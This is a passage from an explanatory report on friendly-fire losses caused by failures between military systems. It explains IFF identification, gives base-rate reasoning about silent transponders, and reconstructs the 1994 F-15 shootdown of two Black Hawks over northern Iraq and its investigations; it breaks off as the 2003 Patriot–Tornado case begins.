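# Fratricide Caused by Failures at the Interfaces Between Military Systems

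## How air forces tell friend from foe, and what an interface is

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an attack by a force on its own or allied people or equipment. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In all three cases separate organizations had built, approved and run the systems involved, and a signal between systems was missing, wrong or misread. In 1994 the radio codes did not match. In the Tornado case, the aircraft's reply never came. The F/A-18 was lost after a false missile track and then an ambiguous order.

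The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put fratricide at 10 to 20 percent of casualties in past wars and judged that no force could ever prevent it entirely. Most victims in large wars are on the ground, but the Board found that attacks on aircraft tend to be the most common kind in operations short of war, such as the patrols over northern Iraq in 1994. It also noted that the worst problems cluster at "seams and boundaries", chiefly the lines between forces on a battlefield, which keep shifting as units move fast. The Board added that when shooter and victim belong to different services, the connection between their equipment, which can consist of procedures as well as hardware, often needs extra attention.

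### Interfaces and how they fail

An interface is any point where one system's output becomes another's input, and a "system" includes the people who run the machine. The code that an aircraft's radio sends to a fighter is an interface. So is a shared track. A track is a system's running record of a detected object's position, speed, identity and class. When a radar aircraft sends one to a missile unit over a data link (a radio network for sharing tracks and orders), the missile crew may act on an identity they did not work out themselves. A spoken order is an interface between the officer who gives it and the crew who carry it out at a console, and it fails if the words mean one thing at headquarters and another at the battery. A flight procedure is also an interface, because planners publish a height and speed for returning aircraft, pilots fly them, and air defense crews need to recognize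 the result on their screens.

A component failure occurs when a part breaks, whereas an interface failure occurs when each part does what its designers and crew set it to do but the parts do not work together. Suppose a helicopter sends code 21, as its orders for the day specify, while a fighter's equipment checks for code 31, as the fighter's orders specify. A technician who tested either aircraft's equipment would find nothing wrong, and replacing it with a new set on the same settings wouldn't help. Replacement is therefore a fair rough test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. The fault in this example is an interface assumption, which is something that one system's design or crew takes to be true of a neighboring system. Each crew assumed that the other had the same code list, perhaps without writing it down or even thinking about it.

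Real accidents often involve both component and interface failures. A transponder losing power is a component failure. If a missile unit's equipment then treats the missing reply as a sign of an enemy, that is also an interface failure. Repairing the transponder's power supply would not stop the equipment from treating the next silent aircraft the same way.

This definition is so wide that an investigator could describe almost any accident as an interface failure. It is useful only if it is limited to cases where each side would pass an honest check on its own. A crew that ignores a clear order would fail that check, as would a radar that puts an aircraft ten miles from its true position. Calling either case an interface failure would hide the fault.

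US tests in the early 1990s suggested how badly systems that work separately can fail together. Patriot units and fighters tried to operate in the same block of airspace instead of in separate zones, and in some cases the simulated fratricide rate exceeded 30 percent. The Defense Science Board thought the figures were too high to take literally. It blamed a complicated concept that nobody had practiced enough, which is more a problem with how the units worked together than with their equipment.

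### How IFF works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system that sends a coded radio question, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. It dates from the Second World War, when radar began to show aircraft too far away for anyone to see their markings. The American Mark XII, the version in use in 1994 and 2003, sends the question on 1030 MHz and the reply on 1090 MHz, the same frequencies civil air traffic control uses.

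An exchange runs like this:

1. An interrogator, which may sit beside a ground radar or aboard an aircraft, transmits a short train of pulses. The pattern of the pulses determines which kind of reply, or mode, the interrogator is requesting.
2. The transponder on the other aircraft receives the pulses and decodes them. If they form a valid question in a mode that the transponder can handle and the crew has switched on, it transmits a reply. Otherwise it transmits nothing.
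3. The interrogator decodes whatever comes back, checks it, and passes the result to the operator or to the computer that keeps the track.

The pilot does nothing during all this. What people have to do, they do beforehand, and it differs by mode.

Mode 1 is an unencrypted code. All coalition aircraft used it over Iraq in 2003, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry into the Tornado loss. Pilots set the unencrypted codes by hand, according to RF Cafe's engineering reference page *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*. Mode 1 works only if the aircraft sends the code in force at that time and place and the people checking its reply have loaded the same code. It offers little protection against an enemy who listens in and copies the code.

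Mode 4 adds encryption. The question consists of four synchronizing pulses followed by up to 32 that carry information, and the transponder replies to a valid question with three time-coded pulses. The equipment at both ends needs the same secret keys, so every ally in the operation must have them. Encryption keeps an enemy from faking friendly replies. The Defense Science Board was more worried that an enemy able to send valid questions could use the replies to track allied aircraft.

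Both modes also need power and working equipment at both ends. A battery without the day's Mode 1 codes cannot use Mode 1, even if the approaching aircraft's crew has set it up correctly. An aircraft whose IFF has lost power cannot reply in any mode. The inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason the aircraft did not reply.

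Planners knew that the encrypted mode, Mode 4, could fail. In December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) described Mode 4 as the primary means of identifying friendly platforms, but also gave procedures for when it did not work normally, including changing the rules for firing and relying more on data links. Mode 5, which has stronger encryption, has since replaced Mode 4. RTX, a manufacturer of the equipment, reports that the responsible US program office stopped generating Mode 4 keys as of June 2020.

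### What a missing reply shows

A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one can have several causes. Enemy aircraft will not give a valid reply, and airliners will not answer a Mode 4 interrogation. A friendly aircraft may also appear silent because its transponder has failed or holds the wrong key, because interference has blocked the reply, or because the interrogator is faulty. The Defense Science Board was mostly careful about this and described IFF as sorting aircraft into those with a friendly reply and those without one. But it once called aircraft that do not reply "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile", which wrongly rules out friendly aircraft.

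The interrogator for the Stinger, a small shoulder-fired missile, distinguishes the possibilities more clearly than the Board's phrase does. It can give four results, none of which means "enemy". According to *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual, a correct Mode 4 reply produces a tone that means "positive friend". If no correct reply comes, the interrogator automatically tries Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, and a reply to that produces a different tone for "possible friend". A wrong reply or none produces a string of short beeps, meaning that the identity is unknown. No tone at all means that the IFF system is defective or not connected.

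How much weight silence deserves depends on who is flying. Take some invented figures: 1,000 aircraft, of which 990 are friendly, and IFF that fails on 2 percent of the friends. About 20 friends will be silent, along with all 10 enemies, so two silent aircraft in three are friendly. In general, if *f* is the friendly share of the traffic, *m* is the share of friends that fail to reply, and no enemy ever manages a valid reply, then

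P(friend | silence) = *fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*).

If friends and enemies are equal in number, the same 2 percent failure rate means that a silent aircraft has about a 2 percent chance of being friendly, compared with 66 percent in the earlier case. A side that dominates the air, as the coalition did over Iraq, is much closer to the earlier case, so its crews have the most reason to doubt that a silent aircraft is hostile. They would also want to know the failure rate, *m*, which was hard to find out in 1996. The Defense Science Board heard conflicting accounts of how well Mark XII performed in the field and asked for a thorough evaluation.

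### From radar detection to the decision to fire

The U.S. Army (2020) divides engaging air threats into building a picture of the airspace, classifying and identifying every track, judging the threat each one poses, and controlling the units that fire. Several systems share this work.

AWACS is a radar aircraft whose crew monitor the airspace and direct other aircraft. It carries a long-range interrogator, so its crew can often identify aircraft for fighters when the fighters cannot identify them themselves.

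Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, an overview from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Its designers meant it for use against aircraft, and later versions can also engage ballistic missiles. The Patriot firing unit is called a battery and has a radar, a control station where the crew sit, and up to eight launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries from its own control center, where a tactical director and an assistant work at two consoles.

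Suppose an aircraft flies toward such a battery. The radar detects it, starts a track, and passes the track data to the computer in the control station. This is the first handover. From here on, the crew work from a symbol on a screen.

The battery's interrogator then sends an IFF query. This handover is between two organizations, because its success depends on a transponder that another organization installed and set. The battery adds the reply, or the lack of one, to the track.

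Next, the system has to determine what the object is and whose it is. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) includes both steps in its outline of the Patriot decision cycle. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. The first step, classification, assigns the track to a type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions, so they directly threaten the battery. The second step, identification, determines whose the object is. In the Patriot of 2003, missing evidence about identity could affect classification, because the system recognized hostile missiles partly by the lack of an IFF response, which the Ministry of Defence lists among their characteristics along with flight profile. The computer shows the crew the result as a symbol,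 without the reasons for it.

Other units may have better information about an aircraft, and data links exist to share it. But according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, a battery's only digital link was Patriot's own internal one. Link 16 and the other networks that carry tracks from outside ended at battalion headquarters. If an AWACS crew had identified an aircraft as friendly, that information had to go to the battalion and then to the battery. If either connection failed, the battery had only voice radio and its own radar picture, or the radar picture alone.

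Rules of engagement are the orders that define when a unit may fire on a target it has identified. In the 1991 Gulf War, a fighter pilot needed all three of these before firing: no friendly IFF reply, a positive sign that the target was hostile, and a report from an outside source such as AWACS. Friendly fire brought down no aircraft in that war, although the Defense Science Board did not attribute this to the rules alone. Iraq posed no serious air threat, so commanders could also hold back the missile units on the ground.

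Some aircraft, including the F-18, could not take part in the air-to-air fighting in the Gulf War because they lacked the equipment to satisfy its strict rules. The Board described the general tradeoff with a pair of curves. As a force fires more freely, it loses fewer people to the enemy but kills more of its own, and total losses are lowest somewhere between never firing and firing at everything. Better identification moves that point toward freer firing. Whoever writes the rules therefore relies on an estimate of how well identification works, and an error in that estimate affects every unit that follows the rules.

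A Patriot battery normally needed outside permission to fire. Patriot units operated under Air Force control, and orders reached a battery through its battalion. Self-defense was the exception in March 2003, when a crew that believed an anti-radiation missile was targeting it could fire at it without outside permission.

The last handover is between the crew and the weapon, and it works differently in Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system will not fire unless an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator stops it. Under *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, another Army manual, the operator can override any automatic engagement, so a person has final control in both modes. Anybody sending orders to a battery has to know which mode it is in, because the mode determines whether the system fires if the operator does nothing.

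Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where ambiguous objects are common, and the first guidance to its crews was to leave the automatic mode off. But engagements against ballistic missiles move too fast for a person to direct each step, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few chances to influence how the system reaches a result.

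## Mismatched settings: the Black Hawks shot down in 1994

In 1994, two fighter pilots flew past a pair of Black Hawk helicopters, looked at them, and shot them down. An AWACS crew had been following the helicopters on and off for two hours.

The fighters and the helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and 12 other countries set up in April 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Air Force fighters patrolled the zone, while Army Black Hawks flew people and supplies for the Military Coordination Center, the coalition's liaison office in the Iraqi town of Zakhu. One commander led the whole task force, but below him the fighters and the helicopters had largely separate chains of command.

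Most public information about the shootdown comes from an Air Force accident board, which heard 137 witnesses in six weeks, and from a review of the board's work, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). The review was done by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Leveson, Allen and Storey, researchers in safety and software engineering, later analyzed the case in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Their paper is the better source on procedures and radios, but it differs from GAO's report on a few facts.

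### From take-off to the second missile

Published timelines differ by an hour. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* puts the helicopters' takeoff at 08:22 and the shootdown at 10:30. The Virginian-Pilot (1994) gives 9:22 and 11:30, which it calls local time. Both events differ by exactly an hour, so the sources probably used different time zones. All times below follow the later clock, which Stars and Stripes (1994) also used in its summary of the accident board's report. The two newspapers still differ by a minute or two in places.

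At 9:22 two Black Hawks, call signs Eagle 1 and Eagle 2, took off from Diyarbakir in Turkey. The crew of the AWACS, which was already airborne, picked them up by radar and radio and found that at least two of their IFF modes were working. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone about an hour later, landed at Zakhu, and left again at 10:54 with 26 people aboard: 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turks, two Britons and one French official. The helicopter crews told the AWACS crew they were heading for "Lima", the code word for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone.

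Two F-15s had left Incirlik, another Turkish base, at 10:35 to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before the rest of the day's flights came in. They checked in with the AWACS at 11:05. At 11:12, the Black Hawks flew down into a mountain valley and faded from the AWACS screens. At 11:15, the F-15s checked in with the officer aboard the AWACS who represented the operation's air commanders. Nobody mentioned helicopters in either call. The F-15s entered the zone at 11:20, and two minutes later the lead pilot detected a low, slow-moving contact on radar, 40 nautical miles away.

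The table compares the fighter pilots' actions over the next eight minutes with what appeared on the AWACS crew's displays. The times come from Stars and Stripes, and the account of the displays in the last two minutes comes from GAO.

| Time | Fighters | AWACS displays | AWACS crew's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:22 | Reported the contact | Nothing at that position | "Clear there" |
| 11:23 | Closed on the contact | Intermittent friendly IFF replies nearby | None |
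| 11:25 | Reported it again, at 20 nautical miles | IFF replies at the reported position | "Hits there" |
| 11:26 | Kept closing | Continuous IFF replies | None |
| 11:28 | Flew past; the lead pilot called "tally two Hinds" | Fighters and helicopters too close together to tell apart | "Copy Hinds" |
| 11:29 | Lead pilot reported that he was engaging and told his wingman to arm | Same | None |
| 11:30 | Both fired | Same | None |

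The lead pilot fired a radar-guided missile from about four nautical miles behind the helicopters. Seven seconds later, it hit the trailing helicopter. Kurdish witnesses saw the other helicopter swerve left and right and bank into a narrow valley before the wingman's heat-seeking missile destroyed it. The AWACS crew received the first inquiry about missing Black Hawks 45 minutes after the shootdown, according to The Virginian-Pilot, or an hour after the pilots flew over the wreckage, according to Stars and Stripes.

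### The Mode 1 code

The operation used two Mode 1 codes, one for Turkey and one for the no-fly zone. On that day they were 42 and 52, according to Leveson and colleagues. The F-15 pilots changed from 42 to 52 as they crossed into the zone and assumed that any friendly aircraft inside had done the same. The helicopter crews were still using 42, apparently unaware that the zone had its own code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely flew in the zone with the Turkish code and that nobody had ever told them it was wrong. The mismatch had therefore probably gone unnoticed on many earlier flights.

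Major General James Andrus, the president of the accident board, concluded that the F-15s got no Mode 1 response because of the wrong code. GAO rejected this conclusion because an Air Force task force had reviewed the interrogator settings that the pilots described in testimony and found that, on several attempts, the F-15's equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, regardless of code. The lead pilot had testified to four attempts, but the board's report mentioned only three. The equipment should have displayed a reply with any code on one of those three and on the fourth, which the lead pilot made when he was closer to the helicopters and the AWACS was receiving their replies more and more often. Andrus told GAO that the board had included only the attempts it was certain about, because the pilot's statements on the day did not agree with his later ones.

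GAO called Andrus's conclusion erroneous. That seems slightly too strong. What the task force showed is that his conclusion and the pilots' testimony cannot both be right. If the pilots remembered their settings correctly, the blank display needs some other explanation, and the Air Force never found one. If they misremembered, and their equipment was in fact looking only for code 52, then the mismatch explains the missing Mode 1 reply perfectly well. Either way the two crews really were using different codes. How much that contributed to the deaths is uncertain. (Leveson and colleagues report the task force's finding as one about Mode 4, but GAO's text is clear that it concerned Modes 1 and 2.)

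Mode 2 is an unencrypted mode in which each aircraft has its own code, and the Black Hawks were sending the Mode 2 codes assigned to them in the day's orders. The Airspace Control Order, the operation's standing rules for aircrews, named Modes 2 and 4 as the main ways to identify a friendly aircraft in the zone. But the lead F-15 pilot had told his wingman before take-off that they would use Modes 1 and 4. So the unencrypted mode they planned to rely on was Mode 1, in which the helicopters' code was wrong.

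### The Mode 4 query

The encrypted query should have identified the helicopters as friendly regardless of the code they had set in Mode 1. The lead pilot's display showed a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing for the remaining four or five seconds of the interrogation. He got no reply on later attempts, and neither did his wingman on his one try.

The lead pilot changed his account of the Mode 4 reply. On the day of the shootdown, he said the first interrogation had been negative in Mode 1 and positive in Mode 4. Nine days later, he told the board the positive reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an anomaly in his equipment.

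Andrus could not establish why the query failed. His formal opinion, which GAO reprinted, offers five possible reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- Both pilots may have selected the wrong interrogation mode. That fits badly with the first second, since the lead pilot evidently had Mode 4 selected then.
- Both interrogators may have mishandled the replies. Testers found a few days later that the lead aircraft's set worked in every relevant mode. The wingman's set could not display Mode 4 signals from the test equipment, although two laboratories later took the components from both jets apart and found nothing that would have affected their performance. Pilots who flew the same two jets just before and just after the shootdown had no trouble with them.
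- Both helicopters may have had the wrong Mode 4 code loaded. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the board's report supported this, and his superior agreed with him. The brief valid reply also counts against it, because a reply needs compatible codes at both ends.
- The replies may have garbled each other, since the two helicopters were flying close together on the same code.
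- Mountains may have blocked the line of sight between the fighters and the low-flying helicopters.

Garbling and terrain fit a reply that appears and then vanishes better than the other three explanations, but the evidence does not establish either as the cause. Fire and impact destroyed one helicopter's transponder. A laboratory found that the other helicopter's had been switched on, but could not tell whether it had been fully working. GAO also tried to explain the failure and could not.

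The pilot's interpretation of the signal is more troubling. He had about a second of strong evidence that the helicopters were friendly, then several seconds of silence, which was much weaker evidence that they were not, yet he gave more weight to the silence. Whether this was reasonable depends on how often F-15 sets displayed false friendly replies, and GAO gives no figure for that.

### Radios and frequencies

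The Black Hawks were still on the radio frequency for flights en route through Turkey. The F-15s had switched to the no-fly zone's frequency when they entered the zone, so the helicopter crews heard none of the calls about the unknown contact. If they had, they could have identified themselves in a few words. One helicopter pilot from the same unit testified, according to Stars and Stripes, that he assumed the AWACS crew would tell him if they wanted him to change frequency. The controller in contact with the Black Hawks did not tell them to change.

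The F-15s had new radios with an anti-jamming feature called HAVE QUICK, which the Army helicopters lacked. Both radios worked as their makers intended, but even on a shared frequency the pilots could talk only if the F-15 pilots switched the feature off. The Airspace Control Order listed the types of aircraft for which they should do so, but Leveson and colleagues point out that the Black Hawk was not on the list.

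The task force commander knew that the helicopters stayed on the en route frequency. He testified that his staff had described this as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks had no HAVE QUICK. It kept the helicopters in touch with the AWACS, but nobody changed the fighters' procedures to match, so only the AWACS crew could pass messages between the helicopters and the fighters. In October 1993, six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and said that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. That detail comes from a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, which Leveson and colleagues cite.

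### The tasking order

The Air Tasking Order was the daily schedule of flights, with take-off times and IFF codes. For the Black Hawks, it listed "as required" instead of times, because the Army could not say in advance when it would need them. A fighter pilot who read it would have learned that Black Hawks might fly, but not that two of them were on their way to Irbil that morning.

Better information existed but never reached him. The Military Coordination Center sent the air planners a weekly schedule with too little detail for planning. Its daily updates came too late for the next day's order, and nobody had set up a procedure for getting them to the Air Force staff. The helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. A 1991 reorganization had eliminated a post that linked the Army and Air Force staffs.

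One F-16 squadron had the helicopters' flight plans. Its head had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a Black Hawk. The F-15s didn't fly such low missions, and their leader did not ask for the plans. The task force commander had looked for himself, but what he saw misled him. He happened to fly with the F-16 squadron, saw helicopter schedules in its briefings, and assumed that every squadron had them. He also rode regularly in the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS crews were following them properly.

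The F-15 pilots also had reason to expect no other coalition aircraft, because the Airspace Control Order barred any from entering the zone before the fighters had swept it. The Black Hawks had an official exemption because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots about it. Their briefing that morning covered Iraqi aircraft, mobile missile sites and the political situation in Rwanda, but no one mentioned helicopters.

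Because the order did not give helicopter flight times, fighter pilots normally learned about a helicopter when its crew radioed the AWACS and the AWACS crew relayed the message. On 14 April, the Black Hawk crews radioed the AWACS, but the AWACS crew did not tell the fighter pilots.

### The handover aboard the AWACS

An en route controller handled aircraft going to and from the no-fly zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. When an aircraft entered the zone, the en route controller was supposed to hand it over to the zone controller. The crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Black Hawks usually stayed near the edge of the zone and only for a short time, so two handovers per trip probably seemed a waste of effort, and there was no written guidance on helicopters. Skipping the handovers was harmless as long as the helicopters stayed near the edge.

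On 14 April the en route controller did not hand the helicopters over to the zone controller, because he thought they were still near the boundary. He had heard that they were bound for "Lima", but he didn't know what that meant and did not look it up. The zone controller, who was talking to the fighters, did not know that there were helicopters in his area. In his book on the accident, Snook blames a broken console that kept the two controllers from sitting side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews skipped the handover even when the seating was normal.

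The display made things worse because the crew had set it to show a letter H for the helicopters only while it received their IFF signals. The H disappeared when the signals faded at 11:12. The surveillance officer placed an arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers, to ask about the lost symbol. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished automatically after 60 seconds. He later explained that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. They also shared what their display showed with commanders on the ground and did not want to send out a position they were not sure of. That was a respectable reason to remove a doubtful symbol, but it meant the screen looked the same whether an aircraft's position was uncertain or there was no aircraft.

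The answer "clear there" at 11:22 therefore described the radar screen accurately, but the valley was not clear. At 11:25 the answer was "hits there", which means a radar return. The correct word for an IFF reply was "paints", and AWACS recordings show IFF replies at the position the F-15 pilot had just read out. Sources disagree about who gave the 11:25 answer. Stars and Stripes attributes it to the zone controller, while Leveson and colleagues name the en route controller, which would be worse because he was the one who knew about the Black Hawks.

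The replies were intermittent for about three minutes and then continuous for two more. Four officers could have seen them, but Andrus found no evidence that any of the four noticed or understood the replies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994), the shootdown would almost certainly not have happened if the controllers who knew of the helicopters had told those overseeing the F-15s.

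The crew was poorly prepared and was working together for the first time that day. It had held only one of the two required simulator sessions before deploying, and some members had missed it. The scenario used old maps and did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. The mission crew commander had flown once in three months and did not meet Air Force requirements for the job. Two experienced people were aboard to help the newcomers, but during the intercept one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and sleep. The missing handover procedure was an interface failure, but the crew was also at fault for leaving IFF replies unread for five minutes.

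### The visual pass

Without a steady IFF reply, the F-15 pilots had to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot flew by at 450 knots, about 1,000 feet to one side and 500 feet above. The valley was narrowing, and he told GAO that he was worried about ground fire and hitting the ground, so he stayed high as long as he could. He saw the helicopters for three or four seconds, and his wingman, who was farther away, saw them for two or three.

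The lead pilot thought he saw two Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. A Hind carries weapons on stub wings, and the Black Hawks had external fuel tanks in a similar position. Both pilots said later that they had never seen a Black Hawk with such tanks. The Army had supplied the training photographs, most of which showed helicopters from below, as soldiers see them, but fighter pilots see helicopters from above and often from behind. The training also did not cover the difference in color between the dark green American helicopters and the tan Iraqi ones. The lead pilot checked the helicopters' silhouettes against a book of aircraft pictures that he carried, and they seemed to match those of Hinds.

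He told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters did nothing hostile. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, although he conceded that they could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds. The accident board had a film crew re-create the approach from various heights and distances. Andrus concluded that neither pilot was likely to have made out the Black Hawks' markings at the speed and distance of the real passes.

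The lead pilot then asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took to mean two Hinds. The wingman said afterward that he had meant two helicopters and had not identified them. His reply did not name the type of helicopter, and neither man asked the other to repeat himself. The AWACS crew's "copy Hinds" only acknowledged the lead pilot's own call.

### Who had to ask whom before firing

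At 11:15 the F-15 pilots had called the airborne command element, an officer who could have stopped the intercept. The Airspace Control Order required pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft to report it to him as soon as possible, but the F-15 pilots reported to the controllers instead. Officials told GAO that they had designed the order to slow such encounters down while people on the ground checked.

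He heard the exchange anyway. He testified that he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap, did not believe the pilots were committed to an attack, and had no idea they would act so fast. He expected them to ask for guidance. The pilots had reason to believe he was listening, in the view of the board's senior legal advisor. If so, each side could have taken the other's silence for agreement.

The accident board did not treat the pilots' failure to call the officer as a significant cause, since he knew about the intercept. Its report also quoted a former air commander who said that the post carried no decision-making authority. GAO found that the commander's statement was wrong and that the board had testimony contradicting it. About a week before the shootdown, another officer in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft, and they ignored him at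 first. The director of air operations then met with the F-15 detachment's representative and told him that the officer's word was final. GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, but officials said the episode was well known among the fighter pilots.

It isn't entirely clear what the rules of engagement required. Andrus wrote that the lead pilot fired within them, but Leveson and colleagues hold that he first needed the command element's approval. Both accounts agree that briefings had simplified the rules, and some pilots no longer knew that they were supposed to consider whether an aircraft was defecting or in distress. Under the full rules, pilots would have had to consider this even after correctly identifying an Iraqi Hind.

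The F-15 pilots did not need to hurry. The mission director calculated that they could have flown back to Turkey, refueled, and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. But two F-16s were due in 10 to 15 minutes, and F-16 pilots had made the operation's only fighter shootdown so far. The task force commander thought that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots partly explained the haste. The wingman told GAO that in hindsight the F-15s should have made another pass.

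### Several checks on one false premise

When General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, forwarded the board's report, he noted that the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident and had a series of human, procedural and technical safeguards to prevent this one. That they all failed in one morning seems less surprising if one follows a single belief through them.

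The F-15 pilots believed that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. The standing rules, the tasking order, the briefing and two radio check-ins had all encouraged this belief, and "clear there" was consistent with it. When the lead pilot's display showed a friendly reply, he doubted the equipment rather than the belief. He then flew past the two helicopters in a few seconds, and by that point he no longer had an open mind about what they were. The shape he saw could have been a Black Hawk or a Hind, but because he thought Black Hawks were absent, he was likely to see a Hind. He also expected his wingman to confirm this, so even a vague answer sounded like a confirmation.

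The formula given earlier for the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly shows the problem in its purest form. A pilot who is certain that no friendly helicopters are present sets *f*, the friendly share of the traffic, to 0, and the answer is 0 no matter how often transponders fail. Had he known that Black Hawks were about, he might have put *f* at one half for a slow, low contact. If mountains and faults silenced half of all friendly replies, a silent helicopter would then have had a one in three chance of being friendly. (Both halves are invented.)

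When safety checks share a premise, multiplying their failure rates also underestimates the risk that all of them will fail. Suppose that on one mission in 100 a friendly aircraft is somewhere the fighters do not expect it, and that on those missions each of three checks misses it half the time. Over all missions, each check fails once in 200. Multiplying the three rates as if the checks were independent would predict one shootdown in 8 million missions. The true figure in this example is one in 800, because all the failures occur on the same few missions. In 1994 the situation was worse still, because the outcome of each check influenced the next.

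The premise does not explain everything. At least the en route controller did not hold it, because he knew about the helicopters. The AWACS displays gave correct information for about five minutes, and the lead pilot's own display did so for about a second. These independent sources worked, but nobody in the operation had the job of noticing that they disagreed with the pilots' picture. A second, slower pass might also have overcome the pilots' expectation.

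### What the accident board and GAO concluded

The accident board reported on 27 May 1994. Andrus described a chain of events that began with the task force, which had not given its component organizations clear guidance. As a result, they misunderstood who was responsible for what, and no one fully integrated the helicopters with the rest of the air operation. AWACS crews and even the airborne command element thought Army helicopters were not really part of the operation. The chain ended with the AWACS crew's mistakes, the lead pilot's misidentification, and the wingman's failure to say that he could not confirm it.

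An Air Force task force that reported in September reached a narrower conclusion, that the shootdown did not point to a larger Air Force problem. It named two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew had not provided an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target. The facts in the two accounts are compatible, but the accounts differ over how much weight to give the arrangements those people were working within. An official familiar with the board's report told GAO that more than 130 separate mistakes were involved, which suggests that counting mistakes will not settle that difference.

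GAO did not reinvestigate the shootdown. It judged the board's investigation extensive and properly run, and found no sign that senior officers had improperly influenced it. Besides its objections about the Mode 1 code and the airborne command element, GAO thought the board should have looked at discipline among the F-15 pilots. Officials described so many near-collisions and incidents of unsafe refueling and take-offs that the air staff had held a group safety meeting in late February or early March. The task force commander had repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff but had not got one. GAO believed a fuller report might have affected the disciplinary cases but would not have changed Andrus's conclusion about the cause. It also said it was hard to predict whether a direct call to the command element would have changed the outcome.

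### The disciplinary cases

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. One command handled the cases of the AWACS crew and officers connected with them, and another handled those of the two pilots and five of the operation's senior officers. Only Captain Jim Wang, the senior director, went to trial, and a court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty. Leveson and colleagues give the charge as negligent homicide, but GAO's account of the proceedings is specific. The New York Times reported the verdict on 21 June 1995, according to the source list in US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq*. Another officer received a letter of reprimand as nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters of varying severity, and three faced no action.

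In each case, investigators found a reason to treat someone else's act as decisive. The officer who examined the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, was charged with negligent homicide, but the officer who held his pretrial hearing recommended dropping the charge. The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, had probably announced the attack before May answered him, thereby relieving May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Both the board and the inquiry officer thought Wickson had reasonably taken May's answer as confirmation. Wickson testified at May's hearing under a grant of immunity that still allowed prosecutors to charge him on other evidence. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

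Calling the misidentification independent and unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The AWACS crew's job included telling fighter pilots about friendly aircraft, and a pilot who has heard of none is more likely to mistake one for an enemy. The phrase may well be sound in criminal law, which concerns what one person can fairly be held responsible for, but it poorly describes how the accident happened.

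Families and members of Congress were not satisfied, and the House Committee on National Security held a hearing in August 1995. Six days later the Air Force chief of staff announced further measures. He had found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failure to meet Air Force standards, and he wrote new letters of evaluation for seven of them. He barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS officers, including Wang, from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no evidence that anyone had improperly influenced the disciplinary cases, but it could not rule out such influence because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had decided them.

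## No reply treated as hostile: the Tornado shot down in 2003

An AWACS was still receiving the Black Hawk helicopters' IFF replies when the F-15 pilots fired on them in 1994. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that may have sent no IFF replies all night, without its crew knowing. The battery's computer counted the missing reply as one sign of an incoming missile.

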